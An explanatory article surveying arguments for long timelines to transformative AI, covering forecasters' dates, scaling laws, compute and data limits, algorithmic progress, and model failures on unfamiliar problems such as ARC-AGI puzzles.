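# Arguments for long timelines to transformative AI

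## What a long timeline claims

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. These estimates vary widely. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, the forecaster Ege Erdil (2025) put Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, at the short end, with two or three years until AI surpasses almost all humans at almost everything, and the economist William Nordhaus at the long end, with perhaps more than a hundred. Erdil's own median for AI that can do all remote work was about 20 years, meaning he gave even odds that it would arrive by then. He thought most people would find that aggressive, while most people in the AI field would find it slow.

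What counts as "long" has also shifted. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, a forecast of 10 to 20 years was a short timeline, and a long one meant no sign of human-level AI for 30 years, if it came this century at all. Many people who now argue for long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

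### The milestones

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because forecasters date different events under similar names.

Transformative AI is AI with an economic effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Ord uses the term a little differently, to mean AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, but authors differ on the exact threshold. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). As a test, he proposes training a system on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity. The LEAP panel of experts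 and practised forecasters requires AI that beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost, as Jason Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Lee compares this with the investor Nathan Benaich's prediction "AGI 2027", which has no definition, so it is unclear how anyone will score it. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that existing systems are already AGI.

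Remote work is fully automated when AI can do every job that a person could do from a computer. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, alongside Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at the automation start-up Mechanize, Erdil said he meant "literally everything". He pointed out that a travel agent books flights but spends most of the working day on other things, so software that books flights does not automate the whole job.

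Economists tend to prefer defining transformative AI by a growth rate, because statisticians can measure it. Two common thresholds are growth above 5% a year for a couple of years running and growth of 30% a year. An economy doubles in about 14 years at 5% growth and in under three years at 30%.

The wording of a survey question alone can change the forecast date by decades. In its 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The aggregate answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

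Matthew Barnett, formerly Erdil's colleague at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, holds both a shorter and a longer timeline. In a March 2025 podcast with Erdil, he put the capabilities sufficient for 30% growth 10 to 15 years away, perhaps less, and the growth itself 20 years away, perhaps slightly more. Most of the gap comes from doubt about the economics, since he was only 70 to 80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything, and cheap to run, would produce growth that fast. If that figure is 75%, his probability that the capability exists must reach about 67% (0.5 divided by 0.75) for the growth to have even odds, which happens some years after it passes 50%. Any delay between invention and effect adds to the gap.

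### Late capability, late effect, and no sudden jump

Three different claims circulate under the heading of scepticism about fast AI.

One claim is that the capability itself is far off. In early 2025, Erdil argued that models had improved quickly at mathematics and programming but much more slowly at agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it as circumstances change. Most jobs require agency more than mathematical ability. Besiroglu counted roughly one major new ability every three years over the previous decade and named several that models still lacked.

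A long timeline can also mean that the capability may be near while its economic effect is far off. The Carnegie Endowment's overview of the debate over AI and labour places the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor among "the patient", who expect AI to displace and complement workers gradually over several decades or longer. Someone could accept Hassabis's date for AGI and still hold this view of the labour market.

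The same evidence can support one of these claims and weaken the other. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Nearly everyone underestimated how fast capability and AI revenue would grow, but most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. That record counts against earlier arguments that capability would come late because progress was about to slow. It is equally consistent with a late economic effect and an early one that has yet to begin.

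The remaining claim is that progress will be fast but won't suddenly accelerate. People who make this claim usually doubt that there will be a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research, the resulting better AI does that research faster, and progress speeds up without matching growth in computing hardware. Someone can doubt this and still expect transformative AI soon, since fast, steady progress would also produce it early.

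A simple model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive without assuming an intelligence explosion. An Automated Coder is AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, estimated in August 2026 that AI roughly doubled coding speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. The calculation assumes steady growth with no sudden jump. Every input is open to dispute, but disproving the intelligence explosion would not refute any of them.

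Even so, arguments for long timelines often include evidence against an explosion. Erdil lists his doubts about one among the main reasons for his 20-year median. Those doubts remove a reason to expect AI *sooner* than current trends imply. The trend he uses is the revenue of the chip maker NVIDIA. If that trend continued, revenue would take seven or eight years to reach the level he associates with full automation of remote work. The other dozen years come from a separate premise, that revenue growth will slow. Without that premise, his argument would give a date in the early 2030s, even with his doubts about an explosion.

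A more recent example is *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), in which Karthik Tadepalli reconsiders a finding he had endorsed, that AI was greatly speeding up research at Anthropic. OpenAI asked its researchers how much computing power or staff they would give up to keep the newest models, and Tadepalli calculates from their answers that AI makes a researcher about 1.3 times as fast. He had previously used a figure of 7. If he is right, an explosion in 2027 looks less likely, but the correction does not show that it will take until 2045.

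### The stated dates and their conditions

Stated dates run from 2026 to about 2060, and no two of the forecasts in this table concern quite the same event.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Stated in | Date | Conditions and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, quoted by Forethought | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | January 2025 | 2026–2027 "most likely" | Millions of chips, at least tens of billions of dollars |
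| Kokotajlo and colleagues, quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* | AI that can take over AI research | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Hassabis, quoted by Free Press Journal | AGI: full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | 2028–2029 | None reported |
| Ord, for Forethought | Transformative AI, on his definition | 2026 | Median 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
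| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | April 2025 | Median about 2045 | AI revenue growth slows; 30% chance within 10 years |
| LEAP panel, reported by Lee | AGI: beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work | June 2026 | Median 2050 | Assumes AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Erdil, in Erdil and Barnett | Growth above 5% a year, sustained | March 2025 | Median about 2060 | None stated |

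The year of the statement matters because some of these people have changed their estimates a lot. Hassabis spoke of five to ten years in December 2025, roughly 2030 or sooner in May 2026, and two to three years in October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), although outlets disagree about his earlier figures. Inc. Russia reported that his co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November 2026. The LEAP median, also from 2026, is still 2050.

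A median also leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Ord reproduces a probability distribution from Kokotajlo for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. So the best-known short-timeline forecaster considers a wait of decades a serious possibility, while Erdil's 30% for ten years is a substantial chance of arrival by the mid-2030s.

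Most of the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the technology down, though readers can easily miss this. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had been unclear on this point, with some of its authors assuming one thing and its documentation implying another. It now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gave their dates on the condition that science continues "without major negative disruption". Other forecasters state no condition and probably assume business as usual. If AGI comes late because governments or companies held development back, that would not show that the people who thought AGI technically difficult were right.

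### How developers build and measure current systems

Arguments for late capability mostly concern how developers build AI systems. The leading systems are large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing. Besiroglu refers to tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a rule scores each attempt, and training adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Running the finished model is called inference, and every run uses computing power. Todd attributes recent progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer "thinking" during inference, and better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps.

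Researchers measure computing power, or compute, in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. The compute used in a training run is given as a total in FLOP, and a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second. Erdil assumes that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second and estimates that all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could together perform about 4 × 10^21, equivalent to about four million brains. By Besiroglu's count, the compute used in the largest training runs had by then grown nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

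A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the good ones soon become too easy for the best models. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Once the best models all score near 100%, their scores no longer show which is better. This is one reason Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale so that old and new models can be compared. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 a year. In its model, the project assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points, and that better methods raise the score a developer can reach with the same compute. The index ranks models well, but no score on it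 corresponds to AGI, and converting index points into jobs or output requires a further assumption. The AI Futures Project makes one based on its observation that the leading company's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points.

### How the arguments depend on one another

An argument for late capability usually claims first that current systems lack some ability, such as learning from experience on the job, and second that supplying it will take many years of research. The second claim assumes a pace of research. If human researchers would need fifteen years, research at twice their pace would take seven and a half years, and research at ten times their pace would take eighteen months. The predicted date could therefore be wrong by a decade even if a critic is right about what AI lacks.

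The other disputes therefore depend on the one about automated AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to thezvi, AI that can take over AI research will build better AI, which will soon do everything else.

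Tadepalli replies that people with long timelines usually reject this link. Research inside an AI company may speed up while progress elsewhere waits for data that someone has to collect from work outside the company. METR measured progress towards automating AI research and has no evidence on whether such automation carries over to the rest of the economy. Erdil goes further. He thinks rapid progress needs far more compute and real-world data, which only a much faster-growing economy can supply, and that the economy will grow that fast only after AI has automated much of it. On that view, progress does accelerate, but too late to bring forward the full automation of remote work.

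This dispute matters less for arguments that the economic effect will come late, though it can still affect them. Barnett doubts that human-level AI would bring 30% growth, and that doubt is equally strong whether people or machines do the research that produces such AI.

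## Diminishing returns to scale and the limits of compute and text

Developers have improved language models largely by training them with more compute on more text. One argument for long timelines holds that they cannot keep this up at the present pace. It has three premises:

1. Each equal gain in capability requires a developer to multiply the inputs. Adding a fixed amount each time is not enough.
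2. Developers have multiplied the inputs every year at a rate that the economy cannot support for much longer.
3. When the inputs grow more slowly, nothing else will speed up enough to compensate.

If all of this is true, progress will slow at some point in the next several years, and every milestone that current trends place after that point will come later. The argument does not require progress to stop.

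### The scaling laws

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as training compute rose. Their formula for compute was

L = k / C^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the compute and k is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply compute by 2^20, which is about a million.

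Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that developers had halved the loss once, by using a million times as much compute. A second halving would take another factor of a million, and he thought a third was probably out of reach. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he remarks that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required rose this steeply.

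Later research makes the arithmetic less extreme. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper, which takes its name from a model they trained. Ord notes that loss in their data falls more slowly than a simple power law predicts, and he reads this as even worse scaling. But their own formula offers a milder explanation:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of tokens of training text, and A and B are constants. E is a floor, the loss that remains however good the model is because no one can always guess the next word. The curve flattens as it approaches this floor. If a developer divides compute (C) well between a bigger model and more text, the reducible loss (the part above the floor) shrinks roughly as C^−0.15. Ten times the compute then cuts it by about 30%, and halving it takes about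 90 times as much. The millionfold figure comes from the older formula, which has no floor.

Even on the newer formula, though, a developer has to keep multiplying compute to get the same proportional gain each time. This has been true in practice. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each a visible improvement on the last, and by Ord's figures each step took about 70 times as much compute. Ord explains that companies accepted this because they started small. The necessary training runs were thousands of times larger than any before them but still within a large company's budget, and the possible payoff was enormous. The scaling laws therefore do not by themselves imply a slowdown, which also depends on how much further training can be scaled up.

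### Reinforcement learning

Since 2024 developers have also used compute for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that RLVR has worse returns than pretraining. He estimates that matching the gain from one GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes about a 1,000,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

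He starts with two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot o1's score on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong school students, against compute. When o1 used 100 times as much compute to think about each answer, its score rose from roughly 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. The training curve is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through training would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times the compute. A later graph for o3, o1's successor, fits this estimate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

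Ord then converts this into GPT generations, each of which took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. He cites two studies, one by Andy Jones on board games and one by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI. Both estimate that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does, so it would take six instead of three, or about a million-fold increase.

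The first millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added little to developers' total training compute, because they began from so little. In Ord's illustration, reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, and a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large, and each one after that multiplies it by close to ten. A chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. To increase Grok 4's training compute a millionfold, xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 chips with five entire data centres and use five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected one or two more tenfold increases across the industry that would add little to total compute. A month earlier,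 in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he had allowed for only one.

The estimate is rough. The curves come from one company and one exam, and the conversion to GPT generations relies partly on board games. If matching 100 times the training took only 100 times the inference, the estimate would drop from a million to ten thousand. The curves also track a particular training method, and developers keep changing their methods. Grilo (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, reposts an essay in which Patel complains that optimists use the prestige of the pretraining laws to support claims about reinforcement learning, which he says has no well-fitted public trend. Patel cites Ord's estimate in support. But the lack of a well-fitted trend would weaken pessimistic extrapolations too.

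Later models provide only a loose test of the estimate. Ord found that o3 had to write about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on two benchmarks, which is what he would expect if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published the actual ratio, so the match is suggestive at best. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Models without reasoning training had gained 11 points in almost two years, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Outsiders do not know how much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from more pretraining, longer thinking or better methods. The millionfold figure could still be right, but it was wrong to conclude from it that little improvement was left after GPT-5. Ord himself had predicted another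 jump or two.

### How long compute can keep growing

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 1.4 years. The figure is less certain for recent models because companies now disclose little. The largest training run that Epoch gives an estimate for is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

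Growth this fast requires more money every year, since the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold annually. If developers froze their spending, compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that this has improved by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute would take about 5.8 years (4.5 to 7.5 across the interval). At the longer-run rate of about 30% a year, it would take nearly nine. Some hardware specialists expect slower progress. The blog post *Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress* relays the view of Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, that costs will rise rapidly for smaller and smaller improvements if hardware stops improving fast enough.

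A complete freeze is an extreme case, but there are good reasons to expect slower growth, and the strongest is probably cost. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute can therefore grow faster than the world's for a while as they take a larger share. If theirs quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as total supply. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. To sustain fourfold growth from there, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with better chips. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if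 AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

The companies paying for the expansion also have less cash to spare. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw down savings, borrow or raise money from investors.

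Developers have also lengthened training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which Epoch AI says accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027. If run length stopped growing and other trends continued, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers used more chips at once to compensate.

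The supply of chips and power can also limit scaling. Epoch AI found that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the output of AI chips in 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute cannot grow at twice that pace indefinitely. Epoch AI also sees hints that chip growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant. The largest data centres draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and one that size takes around two years to build.

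So far builders have coped. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, and the total computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. In a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined the possible bottlenecks to continuing current trends until 2030 and judged that each could probably be overcome. This is compatible with the warning about money, because developers can probably find the power and chips for several more years, but the growth rate cannot last much beyond that without a transformed economy. Flat spending would not stop progress, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years as companies added new ones.

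### The stock of public text

The Chinchilla paper also found that developers had been training models too large for the amount of text they used. As compute grows, developers get the most from it by increasing model size and the amount of text in roughly equal proportion, so text becomes a constraint sooner. When compute grows fivefold, the ideal amount of text grows by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of five.

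In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public text written by humans at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. A developer who trained on 30 trillion tokens in 2025 and increased that 2.2-fold each year would reach 300 trillion around 2028, which is within that period. The stock does not include private messages or what people know but never wrote down.

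In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord suggests that a sensible developer might now divide compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference in a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2. He expects the pretraining share to fall as high-quality text runs out.

Synthetic data can make up some of the shortage. Developers can train a model on its own successful attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. Humans only have to write the problems and the checks, and sometimes a program can produce those too. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning can take a system past the human level, because the system finds solutions that aren't in its training text. But he estimates that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP from reinforcement learning as from predicting text. Companies also buy new human data. The researcher Beren Millidge,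 whom Patel quotes, describes billions of dollars going to doctors, scientists and other experts who write questions and worked answers. So running out of public text probably won't stop training, but developers will have to pay for data that used to cost them very little.

### Better algorithms

The strongest reply to the argument is that compute is only one source of progress. Better training methods let a developer reach the same performance with less of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post that its author revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of the rate:

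- Epoch AI finds that the training compute needed for a given performance has halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year.
- Amodei guessed about fourfold a year in 2025.
- Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), get about threefold.

The agreement between the two estimates is only limited support for either, because they measure different kinds of efficiency, which need not improve at the same rate. Epoch measured the compute needed for training. Gundlach and colleagues started from the price of running a model that reaches a fixed benchmark score, kept only open models to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the fall in hardware costs.

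A working figure of threefold allows an estimate of how much a compute slowdown would matter. Growth in effective compute is the growth in compute multiplied by the gain from algorithms. The table assumes that the slowdown begins immediately and that each tenfold increase in effective compute brings the same gain in capability, as the argument's opening premise implies.

| Scenario | Growth in compute per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Wait for a milestone 5 years away at today's pace |
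|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 5× | 15× | 5 years |
| Compute contributes half as much | 2.2× | 6.7× | About 7 years |
| Only chip prices improve | 1.49× | 4.5× | About 9 years |
| Only chip prices improve, and algorithms contribute half as much | 1.49× | 2.6× | About 14 years |

Ord's own forecast is close to the second row. He expects growth in compute to contribute about half as much to progress as it does now. On these numbers, that would delay a milestone from 2031 to 2033 or 2034, still far earlier than Erdil's 2045. A freeze on spending would delay it to about 2035. A delay of decades requires also assuming either that so much capability is still missing that it would take ten or fifteen years to supply even at today's pace, or that algorithmic progress will slow as well.

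Algorithmic progress might well slow, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and because each further improvement may take more research than the last. Ord adds that better algorithms have so far reduced the compute needed for every level of performance by a constant factor, without changing how steeply that compute rises from one level to the next. But he notes that the human mind learns without an internet's worth of text, so a much more efficient method must be possible. If researchers found one, they could run it on all the data centres companies have built for current methods, and progress could jump.

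### Loss, capability and the record since 2024

Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. A small cut in loss can separate a model that writes muddled code from one that writes working code. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates capability gains by ranking models against human professionals. Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best counts as a tenfold improvement. Redwood guesses that a millionfold increase in effective compute improves rank by a factor of 100 million, and that the model also runs faster and in more copies. Under the 2020 formula, the same increase halves the loss. Redwood's guess has little direct evidence behind it, but it shows how much the apparent returns to scaling can depend on the measure used. Ord accepts the general point that real-world effects may grow much faster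 than the technical measures do.

Benchmarks have not shown a slowdown. Epoch AI calculates that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of progress. Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived on the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score, but not on WeirdML, an unusual set of machine-learning tasks. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch cautions that the measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and that other abilities may not have improved as fast. Ord makes the same complaint about benchmarks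 in general. Gundlach and colleagues add that much of the progress on benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run.

In February 2026 Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He expected at most a slight slowdown in 2026, because developers still had some cheap reinforcement learning left and a lot of new compute was about to arrive. He also allowed that a new way of using compute might take over when the present ones run out, as has happened before. The results for 2026 fit his prediction and a forecast of no slowdown equally well. Epoch fitted its trend line to the leading models up to June 2026, and by early September the line had reached 165.3. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166.

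This record shows that progress had not stalled. It is weaker evidence about what happens when growth in the inputs slows, because by every available estimate they were still growing very fast. Epoch's line reaches about 170 at the start of 2027 and, if it continues, about 184 a year later. A best score in the mid-170s at the end of 2027 would support Ord. If the score stays on the line while spending on compute levels off, the argument's third premise is wrong.

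## Failures on unfamiliar problems

Rising benchmark scores are evidence of general ability only if models that do well on a test also do well on work that loosely resembles it. Many sceptics doubt that they do. They point to problems that people find easy but models get wrong, and that resemble little in the training data. They infer that a model's skill comes from training on a vast number of similar examples, and then that general intelligence is far off, because no training set can cover everything a person might have to do. Either inference could be wrong even if the claim before it is right.

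### What counts as unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution problems are unlike the examples a model trained on, and a model generalises out of distribution when it solves them. For example, a model that trained only on sums of up to five digits but can add twenty-digit numbers has generalised out of distribution, presumably because it learned how to carry. A model that has stored "17 + 25 = 42" has memorised the answer. A model that has seen thousands of two-digit sums can often get a new one right by interpolation, because the new sum lies among those it trained on.

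How unfamiliar a problem is differs from how hard it is. A long integral can be difficult even for someone who has practised hundreds, while a newly invented board game can be easy. A system can also have many skills without being able to handle unfamiliar problems. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned 57 Atari games but could not have played a 58th.

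Companies rarely publish the data they train language models on, so outsiders can only guess which problems are unfamiliar to a model. Researchers therefore alter well-known problems or invent new ones, and hope that nothing similar was in the data.

The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence on this idea. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Simplified, his formula averages the following ratio over a range of tasks:

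difficulty of generalising to the task / (built-in knowledge + experience)

The ratio applies only to tasks on which the system reaches the required skill. If one program plays a game well after 100 practice games and another needs ten million to play equally well, the first is more intelligent by this measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, raises the doubt that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence.

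Automating work requires skill, but it doesn't matter how a system acquired that skill. A model could be unintelligent by Chollet's definition and still do most paid work if developers could afford to train it on most paid work. The definition therefore supports a long timeline only if training models on the economy's tasks is impossible or very slow.

### Altered sums and long puzzles

Researchers at Apple ran two of the best-known experiments. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, though the strongest models' scores barely changed.

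Adding one irrelevant clause lowered scores much more, by up to 65%. In one question, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. Even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost about 17 points across such questions. This shows that the models were easy to mislead, but the cause is less clear. Every number in a school problem usually matters, so a model may have reasonably but wrongly assumed that the five did too. The models date from 2024, and the results do not describe current ones.

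In the other experiment, reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles that they could enlarge step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, but the method is the same for any N. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. They also failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves, although they could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers suggested that River Crossing puzzles of that size are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

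*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) offers another explanation, that River Crossing may be harder even though its solutions are shorter. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas River Crossing requires a search among many possible moves. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were also impossible, since six pairs of travellers cannot cross safely in a boat that holds three, and the researchers had counted these as failures by the models. The *Comment* also attributes the Tower of Hanoi failures to limits on output length. In preliminary tests, several of the same models did very well with 15 disks, a puzzle that takes 32,767 moves, when asked for a program that would print the solution.

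Output limits do not explain all of the failures. Shojaee and colleagues note that in the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, well before a model reached its output limit. Writing a program to solve the puzzle is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model that produces one may be recalling it.

Occasional slips could explain much of the collapse. If a model gets each move wrong 1% of the time, it will complete a five-disk puzzle 73% of the time and an eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time, without any sudden loss of understanding. This explanation doesn't fit the results perfectly, though, because the first error came earlier with eight disks than with ten.

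In a later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even with the puzzle divided into short stages. So the models of mid-2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure, which is a weakness for many jobs. But this is poor evidence about how models handle unfamiliar problems, because the Tower of Hanoi is a very familiar puzzle.

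### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a test to go with his definition, and the foundation he co-founded, ARC Prize, has since released two successors. In the first two versions, each task usually gives two to six example pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule is different in every task. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes typical rules, such as making objects fall as if under gravity or deleting everything except the largest shape.

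According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two solved it. Some people without special training can therefore solve each task, though a typical person would not solve them all.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that they come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so a player has to find out by experiment what winning means. The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first contact with a game, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses as its single measure of efficiency. The news site The Decoder, in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, gives the formula for each level:

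score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes 100 actions where the human benchmark is 10 scores 1%. At launch, the benchmark was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A model can therefore finish the game and still score low because it took too many actions.

The table shows how quickly the best scores rose on each version.

| Version | Released | Early scores | Later scores |
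|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024); 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Single digits | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025); 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

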